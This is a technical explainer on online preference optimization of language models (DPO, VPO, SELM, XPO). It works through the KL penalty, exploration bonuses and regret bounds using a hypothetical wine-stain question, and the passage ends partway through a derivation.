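# Exploration bonuses in online preference optimization of language models, and whether they can reach rare harmful behaviors

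## Training a language model on preferences over its own responses

Online preference optimization methods train a language model on judgments of responses it has just produced. They are a branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. In each round, the model answers a prompt at least twice, a person or a second model judges which answer is better, and an update makes the better answer more probable. Because the model learns only about what it happens to produce, several research groups have proposed an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective that pushes the model towards responses it would seldom give. Whether such a bonus could expose rare harmful behavior, or strengthen it, depends on mathematics that almost all of these methods share.

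### Policy, reference model and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability it gives to response y to prompt x. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. Researchers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model π_ref, so that training can penalize the policy for departing from it.

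Suppose a user asks a language model, "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?" A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible responses, but this example groups them into four kinds, with invented probabilities. The reference model recommends a cold soak with detergent 70% of the time and a heap of salt 28.9% of the time. In 1% of responses, it gives careful instructions for using hydrogen peroxide and dish soap, with advice to test a hidden seam first. In the remaining 0.1%, it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas.

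A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better, and the labeler is whoever or whatever gives it. Most of the theory supposes that behind the labels there is a reward r(x, y), a number for each response that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

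The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the rewards in the example are 2 for the peroxide answer, 1 for the soak, 0 for the salt and −3 for the bleach mixture. The soak's reward is 1 higher than the salt's, so a labeler prefers the soak 73% of the time. The peroxide answer's reward is 2 higher than the salt's, which raises the probability to 88%. Even the bleach answer wins against the soak in about 2% of comparisons, so the model allows for an occasional wrong label.

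Those percentages depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all four rewards would not change them. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out that preference data can therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. The model is also a contestable assumption about labelers, because a single number per response cannot represent circular preferences. Some methods do without this assumption, but the derivations below need it.

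### The KL penalty and what β does

Given a reward, the obvious aim would be to make its average as high as possible. RLHF subtracts a cost:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

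In the wine example, a policy that always gave the peroxide answer would get a reward of 2 and have a KL divergence from the reference model of log(1/0.01), about 4.6. With β = 1, its reward minus the KL penalty would be −2.6, far below the 0.72 that the reference model gets with no penalty. With β = 0.1, it would be 1.54, which is higher than the reference model's 0.72.

The best compromise has an exact formula:

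π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective proves that π_opt is optimal, because the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt.

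Here is the optimum for the four answers at three values of β, all of them among the settings that Rafailov and colleagues tried:

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold soak | 1 | 70% | 73.7% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| Salt | 0 | 28.9% | 24.9% | 12.8% | below 0.00001% |
| Peroxide | 2 | 1% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 99.7% |
| Bleach and ammonia | −3 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

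At β = 5 the probabilities barely change. At β = 1 the best answer is three times as probable as before but still rare, because the soak started 70 times more probable and the extra point of reward multiplies the best answer's odds against the soak by only e, about 2.7. At β = 0.1 the same point multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the starting odds hardly matter. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because it allows the trained policy to differ substantially from the reference model. A β of 0.1 is common in practice, but the value means little by itself, since the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β and real rewards have no fixed scale.

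### From the optimum to a loss

The older RLHF method approaches this optimum in two stages, first fitting a separate reward model to the labels and then running reinforcement learning against that model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does it in one stage by solving the formula for the reward.

First take logarithms and solve for the reward:

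r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The unknown reward has dropped out, and the probability of a label now depends on two language models alone. The last step is ordinary statistics: put the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt and choose it so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the loss to minimize is

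−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

averaged over the data.

The implicit reward of a response is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is positive if training has raised the response's probability above the reference model's and negative if training has lowered it. At the β = 1 optimum in the table, the implicit rewards are 1.18 for peroxide, 0.18 for the soak, −0.82 for salt and −3.82 for bleach. Each is the original reward minus log Z, which is 0.82, so the differences between them are unchanged. Every response has an implicit reward, including responses no labeler has seen.

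At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of any label is 50%. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger the worse the implicit rewards order the pair, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

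### The online loop

Nothing in the DPO loss fixes where the pairs come from. Rafailov and colleagues worked with a data set that existed before training began. The online version, in the form that Xie and colleagues set out, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Have the labeler choose between them.
3. Add the labeled pair to the data from all earlier rounds.
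4. Update the policy on the enlarged data set, and return to the first step.

Implementations differ on the third step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo, Zhang and colleagues use each batch of fresh pairs for one update and do not keep it for later ones. They also treat the sampled pair as fixed when they compute the update, so the loss adjusts the probabilities of the two responses, but no gradient passes through the sampling.

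Offline training, by contrast, uses responses and labels collected in advance, often from other models. Guo and colleagues describe two resulting mismatches. The responses may differ from what the policy would produce when training starts, and the policy drifts further from them with every update. Sampling the responses from the starting model fixes only the first mismatch. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, developers scored a small language model's own responses to writing prompts, then trained it on them for a single pass at β = 0.1. This is still offline by Guo and colleagues' definition, because the responses stay fixed while the policy changes.

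Iterative training lies between offline and online training: the policy produces a large batch of responses, trains on all of them, and then produces the next batch. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare these methods by the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online when that number is one and offline when it is infinite. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with a version of GPT-4 as judge. Offline DPO reached 53%, DPO with a refresh every ten updates reached 82%, and fully online DPO reached 83%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the offline model solved 54%, while refreshing every 100 updates and refreshing every update both gave about 59%. Occasional refreshes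 therefore provided most of the benefit. The reward model, the loss and the starting model were the same throughout the instruction-following runs, so the age of the responses is the most likely cause of the gap.

The reference model can also stay fixed or be updated during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried both and found that, on mathematics, response length was more likely to collapse with a fixed reference model. The online method in *Humanline* (2025) reloads the policy and the reference model together from the latest checkpoint at the start of each round, so β penalizes distance from the previous round's model instead of the original model. If each round reached its exact optimum under the same reward, the multiplications would compound, and ten rounds at β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the wine example, peroxide would end at 99.7%.

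### Who gives the labels

In RLHF, language models now often supply the preference labels. People labeled the summaries and dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used, but an online loop needs labels faster than people can provide them. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behavior after about 2,000 updates, which took some 256,000 samples, and they used a large language model, PaLM 2-L, as the labeler. Its choices matched human ones in about 70% of comparisons. This is within the range of agreement among people that Rafailov and colleagues reported, which was 65% for one pair of summarization systems and 87% for an easier pair.

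The quality of the labeler can determine whether online training beats offline training. When Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L as the labeler, an automatic judge preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's 82% of the time. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeler, the online policy won only 36% of the time, although human raters scored those two policies about equally.

Other experiments use a reward model, a network that scores each response. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses per instruction and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. Their reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores, and responses grew longer as online training continued. In *AERO* by Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), a recent fully online method, the policy generates 20 candidates for each prompt and the algorithm picks two. A reward model, standing in for a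 human judge, labels the pairs for prompts where a label seems most useful. The algorithm labels the other pairs with a set of smaller reward models that it trains along the way.

Developers of released models also use automatic labels, often offline. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on pairs judged by a GPT model and pairs in which the stronger model's response was assumed to be better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind. For the Arabic-centered model *Jais 2* (2026), a frontier language model provided the preferred responses.

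### What ends up in the data

Any labeler can judge only responses that already exist, which in the fully online loop means responses the policy sampled. In the wine example, two draws from the reference model include the peroxide answer about 2% of the time and the bleach answer about 0.2% of the time. Drawing 20 candidates raises these figures to about 18% and 2%, but the labeler compares only two of the 20.

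A round that compares the soak with the salt also changes the probabilities of the other two answers, because the same network weights produce all four and their probabilities must add up to one. No label indicates whether those changes are in the right direction. As the policy changes, so does the chance of sampling each answer. At the β = 1 optimum, about 6% of pairs include the peroxide answer and roughly one in 23,000 includes the bleach answer.

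## Passive and deliberate exploration, and when passive sampling fails

Xie and colleagues define passive exploration as sampling responses directly from the current policy, with no explicit mechanism for encouraging diversity. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as relying on the randomness of the policy's sampling. Ordinary online DPO and its iterative version both explore passively.

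Deliberate exploration, which many papers call active exploration, changes the training objective or the choice of responses so that the loop produces less-explored responses more often. An exploration bonus changes the objective. Zhang and colleagues write the general form as the DPO objective plus α·G(π), where G(π) is the bonus and α is its weight. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) instead changed how responses are chosen and left the language model unchanged. Their best method picks each response with the probability that it is the best one, given a separate network's uncertainty about the rewards.

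### Techniques that resemble deliberate exploration

Deliberate exploration requires an estimate of what the labels so far have left uncertain, but several common ways of getting more varied responses do not use one.

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the policy's distribution as it generates text. Temperature normally acts on each token, but its effect is easier to see on whole answers, where a temperature of 2 would make each answer's probability proportional to the square root of its original value. In the wine example, the peroxide answer would rise from 1% to 6.6%, and the bleach answer from 0.1% to 2.1%. The rarest answer's probability grows by the largest factor, regardless of how good the answer is. It would grow just as much if a labeler had already rejected the answer a thousand times, unless training had changed the policy. A higher temperature is therefore a noisier form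 of passive exploration.

Some developers, including Lanchantin and colleagues, train on the best- and worst-scoring of n sampled candidates. Xie and colleagues call the version with eight candidates a heuristic exploration strategy. Eight draws give a rare answer four times as many chances to appear as two. But all eight come from the policy, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would take 125,000 rounds on average to appear. The method also selects candidates by score alone, even if earlier labels have already established how good those answers are.

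Entropy regularization looks more like an exploration bonus, because it adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that it is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible response the same probability. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so this term mostly pushes a language model towards text that nobody wants, and it does not weaken with more trials. The bonus in Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, does weaken. It is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried an option, so after 100 trials it is a tenth of what it was after one.

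### A case in which passive exploration fails

Xie and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.1 that passive exploration can leave a policy stuck for a very long time. Their example has one prompt and two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. The reference model gives the better response a small probability, exp(−1/(8β)). For up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one labeled pair each, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces scores at least 1/8 below the best attainable value of reward minus KL penalty.

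The argument has four steps:

1. In the first round, both draws return the worse response with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
2. The labeler then compares a response with itself. The two implicit rewards in the DPO loss are equal, so the loss is log 2 whatever the policy, and its gradient is zero. The reference model remains as good a minimizer as any other policy.
3. If the policy stays where it is, the next round has the same odds. The chance that this continues for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37%.
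4. Meanwhile, a much better policy exists. Always giving the better response earns a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of log(1/ε), which costs exactly 1/8 after multiplication by β. That leaves 7/8, while the reference model gets only slightly more than 1/2. The difference is 3/8 − ε/2, which is at least 1/8 as long as ε is no more than 1/2.

The exponential arises because a smaller β makes rarer responses worth reaching. Moving all the probability to a response with reference probability ε incurs a KL penalty of β·log(1/ε). If β is halved, a response with reference probability ε² incurs the same penalty, and passive sampling must wait for that much rarer response. For a given reference model, β doesn't affect how long a particular response takes to first appear. A response with a probability of 1% takes about 50 pairs at any β.

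The formula gives these values:

| β | Reference probability of the better response | Rounds the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | about 6 |
| 0.03 | 1.6% | about 32 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.00037% | about 134,000 |

Xie and colleagues state the proposition for β below ⅛·log 2, about 0.087. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 and got their best results at 0.03. Xie and colleagues ran their own experiments at 0.1, which is above their proposition's limit, and the formula would cover fewer than two rounds there anyway. Even 260 pairs is far fewer than the 256,000 samples that Guo and colleagues used, although theirs were spread over many prompts and the example has only one. Taken at face value, the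 bound is a practical obstacle only near the bottom of the usual range.

The bound is stronger than the table suggests, partly because the constant in the exponent is conservative. Setting ε to exp(−1/(4β)) and repeating the four steps still leaves a shortfall of at least 1/8. The bound then covers about 74 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.02.

The scale of the rewards matters more. With rewards of 1 and 1/2, a Bradley-Terry labeler picks the better response only 62% of the time. If the rewards were 10 and 5, the labeler would pick it 99.3% of the time, and a β of 0.1 would behave as 0.01 does in the table, because only the ratio of reward to β counts.

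Other features of the proof limit how far it applies to language models. It is a worst-case result, showing only that some bad reference model exists, and even with that model the probability of failure is about 37%. Training in the proof can also choose between only two policies, the reference model and the optimum. Finally, two long responses from a real language model are almost never identical, so the loss is almost never flat. Training on two different mediocre answers changes the policy, which raises or lowers the probability of the better answer.

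### Concentrability and coverability

How long passive sampling takes depends on how well the reference model covers the responses that a good policy would give. Xie and colleagues use two measures of coverage, both defined over the set of policies that training could select.

Concentrability is the largest value that π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) takes for any response y and any policy π in the set, where π_ref is the reference model. A concentrability of 1,000 means that some policy in the set gives some response 1,000 times as often as the reference model does.

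Coverability replaces the reference model with the best possible sampling distribution:

coverability = minimum over μ of [ maximum over π and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ].

Here μ can be any distribution over responses, including one that no existing model produces.

If training on the wine question could select only the reference model or the optimal policy at β = 0.1, concentrability would be about 100, because the optimal policy gives the peroxide answer 99.7% of the time and the reference model gives it 1% of the time. Coverability would be at most 2, because when μ is an equal mixture of the two policies, neither policy gives any response more than twice as often as μ does. In the example behind Proposition 2.1, with β = 0.01, concentrability is about 268,000 and coverability is still at most 2.

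This gap limits how much deliberate exploration can improve on passive sampling. The bound for XPO, Xie and colleagues' method, grows with coverability, while the bounds for earlier passive methods grow with concentrability or similar quantities. But low coverability means only that a good sampling distribution exists. The coin toss above requires the optimal policy, which training is meant to find.

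Coverability can also be high. If any one of 1,000 responses could be the only good one, and the set contains a policy for each possibility, the best μ is uniform and coverability is 1,000. Any method must then try the responses more or less one by one. The general upper limit for text is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is astronomically large. Xie and colleagues note that coverability can be much lower than this limit if the policies in the set are similar to one another or spread their probability widely.

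### The case for passive sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Greedy sampling treats the current reward estimate as correct and samples from the policy that would be optimal under it, with no exploration bonus. They prove that regret, the total shortfall in KL-penalized reward over all rounds, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Greedy methods have no such guarantee in most bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees how well each choice turns out.

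The greedy guarantee depends on the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a response's probability under the optimal policy is within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference model. Any response with non-negligible probability under the optimal policy therefore has some probability under the reference model too. Wu and colleagues draw one response in each pair from the reference model, as does the theoretical form of XPO, so these responses keep appearing in the data. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can fail at small β even when the reference model has good coverage. The greedy guarantee therefore does not automatically extend to online DPO as most people run it.

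The frequency of useful responses depends on exp(1/β), which also multiplies the regret bound. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Ji and colleagues list the full dependence as (1/β)·exp(2/β), which is larger still. A policy's regret in any one round is at most a small constant, so at β = 0.02 the bound is uninformative for a training run of any feasible length. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the exponential factor as a drawback of dropping the bonus.

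They also compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods, which act on the highest reward estimate consistent with the data. In their simulations, regret grew at very similar rates under both, though slightly higher for greedy sampling. But the simulations had six possible responses and β = 1, so the optimal policy made no response more than 2.7 times as probable as the reference model did. Passive exploration should do well under those conditions, so its success is weak evidence about how it performs when β is small.

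Proposition 2.1 is consistent with the greedy guarantee. Wu and colleagues' theorem describes what happens at a fixed β as the number of rounds grows without limit, and the proposition describes what happens in earlier rounds. In Xie and colleagues' example, the policy loses at least 1/8 per round for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, a total of at least exp(1/(8β))/16. Greedy sampling gets stuck in the same way if ties between equally good reward estimates are broken unfavorably. A general bound for greedy sampling must therefore grow exponentially in 1/β, although the exponent could be smaller than the one Wu and colleagues prove.

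Optimistic methods can avoid this exponential growth in regret. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for one such method that is logarithmic in the number of rounds and proportional to 1/β. For a fixed list of K options, Ji and colleagues show that regret grows as K/β, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. This holds once the number of rounds exceeds K/β², which is 20,000 for two options at β = 0.01. In shorter runs, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in ordinary bandit problems with no KL penalty.

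In the two-response example with β = 0.01, passive sampling needs about 134,000 pairs for a 63% chance of producing the better response at least once. With the bonus of Ji and colleagues, set for a million rounds and a 5% error allowance, the untried response has a 50% chance of being chosen after about 250 trials of the other one. Their algorithm has an easier task in one respect, because it receives a noisy reward for each choice instead of a preference label.

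Some results depend on an exponential that doesn't appear explicitly in them. Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that a two-stage sampling method with no bonus is efficient if the reference model has good coverage. The number of samples it needs includes a term D²/β², where D² compares the largest disagreement between two candidate reward functions on a single response with their average disagreement over the reference model's samples. If the candidates disagree only about one response, which the reference model produces with probability ε, then D² is 1/ε. In Xie and colleagues' example at β = 0.01, 1/ε is again about 268,000.

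D² can also be fairly small, which is a serious argument for passive sampling. If the reward depends on features that many responses share, labels on common answers can establish how good a rare answer is before anyone samples it. A labeler who consistently prefers wine-stain advice that mentions testing a hidden seam has already given some information about the peroxide answer. This can't happen in the two-response example, because comparing the worse response with itself reveals nothing about the better one.

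Kim and colleagues make the strongest case for ordinary online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. They argue that each update improves the policy's coverage. In the wine example, 1,000 pairs from the reference model would include the peroxide answer about 20 times. If training on them raised its probability to 9%, about 17% of the next pairs would include it. Kim and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, the distance to the optimal policy shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Offline DPO needs four times as much data to halve its error, and poor coverage has its full effect throughout. Online training can therefore be much better than offline training, even without a bonus.

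But the batches must exceed a coverage threshold, which in the worst case is exponential in 1/β. A first batch of ten pairs would miss the peroxide answer 82% of the time, leaving the model no example of it to learn from. Kim and colleagues, citing Proposition 2.1, call the threshold inevitable when sampling starts from the reference model. They object that many deliberate methods require complex and often impractical objectives, but they also choose responses deliberately to remove the threshold. They draw half of the samples from a fixed distribution designed to cover every direction in a space of response features. This version needs only two rounds, but it requires known features and a separate optimization for every prompt.

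The theorems do not conflict, but they don't establish which one describes real training. That depends on how rare the better responses are under an actual reference model, and on how much labels on common responses help predict labels on rare ones. If they don't help at all, so that a response must be sampled before anything can be learned about it, passive exploration takes about 50 pairs to find a response that the model produces 1% of the time, and about 500,000 pairs to find one that it produces one time in a million.

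## How optimism becomes a bonus term

Most exploration bonuses are based on optimism, which, unlike passive sampling, accounts for how uncertain a response's reward still is given the labels. An optimistic learner acts on the highest estimate of reward consistent with the data so far, so it assumes that a response no labeler has judged is as good as it could plausibly be.

Suppose labelers have compared the cold soak answer with the salt answer 1,000 times and have never seen the peroxide answer. Their labels determine the difference between the first two rewards to within about 0.14, but may leave the peroxide answer's reward highly uncertain, so an optimistic policy tries it. Xie and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, both helpful. If the favorable estimate is right, the policy earns a high reward. If it is wrong, as it would be for the bleach answer, the labeler rejects the response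 and the estimate falls. An estimate that is too low may never be corrected, because a policy that acts on it seldom produces the response.

### Optimism without confidence intervals

The classical optimistic method computes an upper confidence bound for every option, which is its estimated reward plus a margin of error, and chooses the option with the highest bound. The margin is easy to compute for a short list of options, as with the bonus of Ji and colleagues, which is proportional to 1/√N. It is hard to compute for text because N is zero for almost every possible response, so the margin has to reflect how much we can infer about a response from the labels on others. If the reward were a weighted sum of a few known features, the labels would confine the weights to an ellipsoid, whose shape would determine the margin. For a large neural network, nobody has a practical way to describe all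 the weights that fit the labels.

Mei and colleagues, who introduced value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), give this difficulty as a key reason earlier methods such as online DPO left out optimism. A separate network that estimates uncertainty, like the one Dwaracherla and colleagues used, can approximate the margin, but developers have to train that network too.

VPO needs no margins, because it biases the reward estimate itself. The idea comes from control theory, where Kumar and Becker proposed it in 1982. Instead of looking for the reward function that fits the labels best, the method solves

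minimize over r: L(r) − α · J(r).

L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, the usual measure of misfit. J(r) is the highest average of reward minus KL penalty that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The positive number α sets the strength of the optimism.

This has the effect of a confidence interval, but nobody has to compute one. Of all the reward functions that fit the labels at least as well as the solution r̂, r̂ has the highest best achievable value, J(r̂), because any function with a higher value would have been the solution instead. A larger α allows a worse fit. Overrating an answer nobody has judged does not increase L, whereas overrating the salt does, because it contradicts hundreds of labels.

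### Deriving the bonus

As written, the objective has no minimum. Adding 10 to every reward leaves L unchanged but raises J by 10, and this can be repeated without limit. Mei and colleagues prevent this by choosing a fixed calibration distribution over responses, π_cal, and allowing only reward functions whose average over it is zero. J(r) then measures how much better than π_cal the best policy could do.

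The remaining difficulty is that J(r) requires the optimal policy for every candidate r. The closed form behind DPO removes it in five steps:

1. If r is the true reward, the optimal policy π_r reaches a value of β log Z(x) on prompt x, so J(r) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts.
2. DPO's formula for the reward, rearranged, gives β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) for every response y.
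3. The left side does not depend on y, so the right side has the same value for every response. Its average over any distribution is therefore also β log Z(x). Averaging over π_cal gives J(r) = E_cal[ r(x, y) ] − β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].
4. Centering makes the first average zero, which leaves J(r) = −β · E_cal[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].
5. Writing the trainable policy π in place of π_r turns L into the DPO loss, as in the derivation of DPO. The part of J that contains only π_ref does not change during training, so it can go.

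The result is

minimize over π: DPO loss + αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ].

The exploration bonus penalizes the log-probability of responses from the calibration distribution, so training lowers their average log-probability as far as it can while still fitting the preference labels.

The formula holds in the wine example. When β = 1, π_cal is the reference model, and the rewards are the true ones, the best achievable value is 0.818 and the reference model's average reward is 0.717, a difference of 0.101. The optimal policy's implicit rewards average −0.101 over the reference model's responses, from which the formula gives the same difference of 0.101.

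The whole bonus comes from the average that centering subtracts, so the choice of π_cal determines which responses training moves away from. DPO's implicit reward is already shifted so that Z(x) equals 1 for every policy. Without centering, substituting this reward into J would therefore give zero for every policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) uses this fact to argue that such bonuses are not truly optimistic.

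When π_cal is the reference model, J(r) equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This bonus averages over the reference model's responses and is large if the policy almost never gives some of the responses that the reference model gives. The KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has the opposite sign but does not cancel the bonus, because it averages over the policy's own responses and is large if the policy often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives.

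For offline data, the sign of the bonus flips. No labeler will judge the policy's new responses, so nothing corrects a reward estimate that is too high. Mei and colleagues therefore add α · J(r) to the misfit instead of subtracting it, which favors reward functions with a low J(r). The same five steps then produce a term that raises the log-probability of the calibration responses. If those are the preferred responses in the data set, the term trains the policy to imitate them. Other researchers had already added similar terms to the DPO loss because DPO can make preferred responses less probable.

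### Three methods from May 2024

Two other groups published nearly the same bonus in the same month. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, proposed a method they call SELM, and Xie and colleagues proposed exploratory preference optimization, or XPO. SELM starts from a reward fit that favors a high maximum reward, measured relative to the reward of a response from the reference model. Subtracting that response's reward does the same job as centering. Mei and colleagues note that both methods amount to VPO with a particular calibration distribution, but the three algorithms differ in ways that matter:

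| | SELM | VPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses whose probability the bonus lowers | The response just sampled for each prompt | Responses from π_cal, or in one experiment from a buffer of earlier labeled pairs | The reference model's responses from all rounds so far |
| Reference model | Replaced by the new policy after each round | Fixed | Fixed |
| Source of the pairs | Best and worst of three: one fresh response and two from an existing data set | Both from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference model |

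In SELM, if the fresh response ranks between the two existing ones, it does not enter the preference pair, so no label directly affects its probability, but the bonus still lowers it. If the fresh response ranks first, the DPO loss raises its probability while the bonus lowers it.

Replacing the reference model changes what the bonus discourages. Suppose labelers approve of the peroxide answer in the first two rounds and it becomes the policy's usual answer. In the third round, SELM samples mostly peroxide answers and discourages them, and only the labels keep the policy giving them. XPO still draws its calibration responses from the original model, which recommends a cold soak most of the time, so it hardly discourages the peroxide answer.

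XPO can also use other distributions. In one variant Xie and colleagues describe, the second response in each pair comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy, and the bonus lowers the probability of everything the policies have sampled so far. Their experiments were simpler than the theoretical algorithm, with three rounds, a fixed reference model, and a large batch of pairs drawn from the current policy in each round.

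Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM's bonus not only pushes the policy away from familiar responses but also steers it towards more rewarding ones, whereas DPO favors unseen responses indiscriminately. They show that, for responses drawn from the policy, the downward push is proportional to π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), which is large when the implicit reward is low. But the implicit reward is the policy's own estimate. If training on other pairs lowers the probability of an answer that nobody has judged, its implicit reward falls too, and the bonus pushes it down further.

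Their supporting theorem does not solve this problem, because it only restates that the bonus makes the reference model's responses less probable. The theorem states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from whichever distribution minimizes implicit reward plus a KL penalty, but the proof shows that this distribution is always the reference model, regardless of which policy supplies the implicit rewards or how wrong those rewards are.

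### XPO's guarantee

XPO has the strongest theory of the three. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, and sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Have the labeler choose between them, and add the pair to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Find the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus α times the sum of log π(y|x) over all the reference model's responses so far.

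The algorithm returns the policy from the round with the highest reward minus KL penalty, which developers can estimate on validation data. XPO's α includes the factor β, which is written separately in VPO.

Xie and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. The set of policies that training can select, Π, must contain the optimal policy. Every policy in the set must also give every response an implicit reward between −Vmax and Vmax, so no policy can make a response infinitely more or less probable than the reference model does. For a suitable α, the returned policy then falls short of the best attainable value by at most

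constant · (Vmax + Rmax) · exp(2·Rmax) · √( C · log(|Π|·T/δ) · log²T / T ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here T is the number of rounds, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and C is coverability. Because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels. The number of policies matters only through its logarithm.

Importantly, the bound has no exp(1/β) factor, which passive online DPO cannot avoid in the worst case. VPO's bound also grows exponentially in 1/β. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Mei and colleagues prove that VPO's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the bound contains the factor exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the weights. For B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000.

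The factor enters VPO's proof because both responses in a pair come from the current policy, while the bonus uses responses from π_cal. The policy may have almost stopped producing those responses, so its pairs can carry very little information about them. XPO avoids this mismatch by drawing one response in each pair from the distribution that its bonus uses. For a theoretical version of SELM, Zhang and colleagues use a technique they credit to Xie and colleagues to prove a bound containing exp(2R), where R limits log(π/π_ref) itself. This log ratio can grow in proportion to 1/β, so the bound may still hide an exponential dependence on 1/β.

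### Why a bad round is informative

The proof of XPO's guarantee rests on an identity that splits a policy's shortfall into two parts:

shortfall of π = β · E_ref[ log π(y|x) − log π_opt(y|x) ] + E[ predicted lead − true lead ].

The lead is the reward of a response drawn from π minus the reward of a response drawn from the reference model. The predicted lead uses π's implicit rewards, and the true lead uses the actual rewards.

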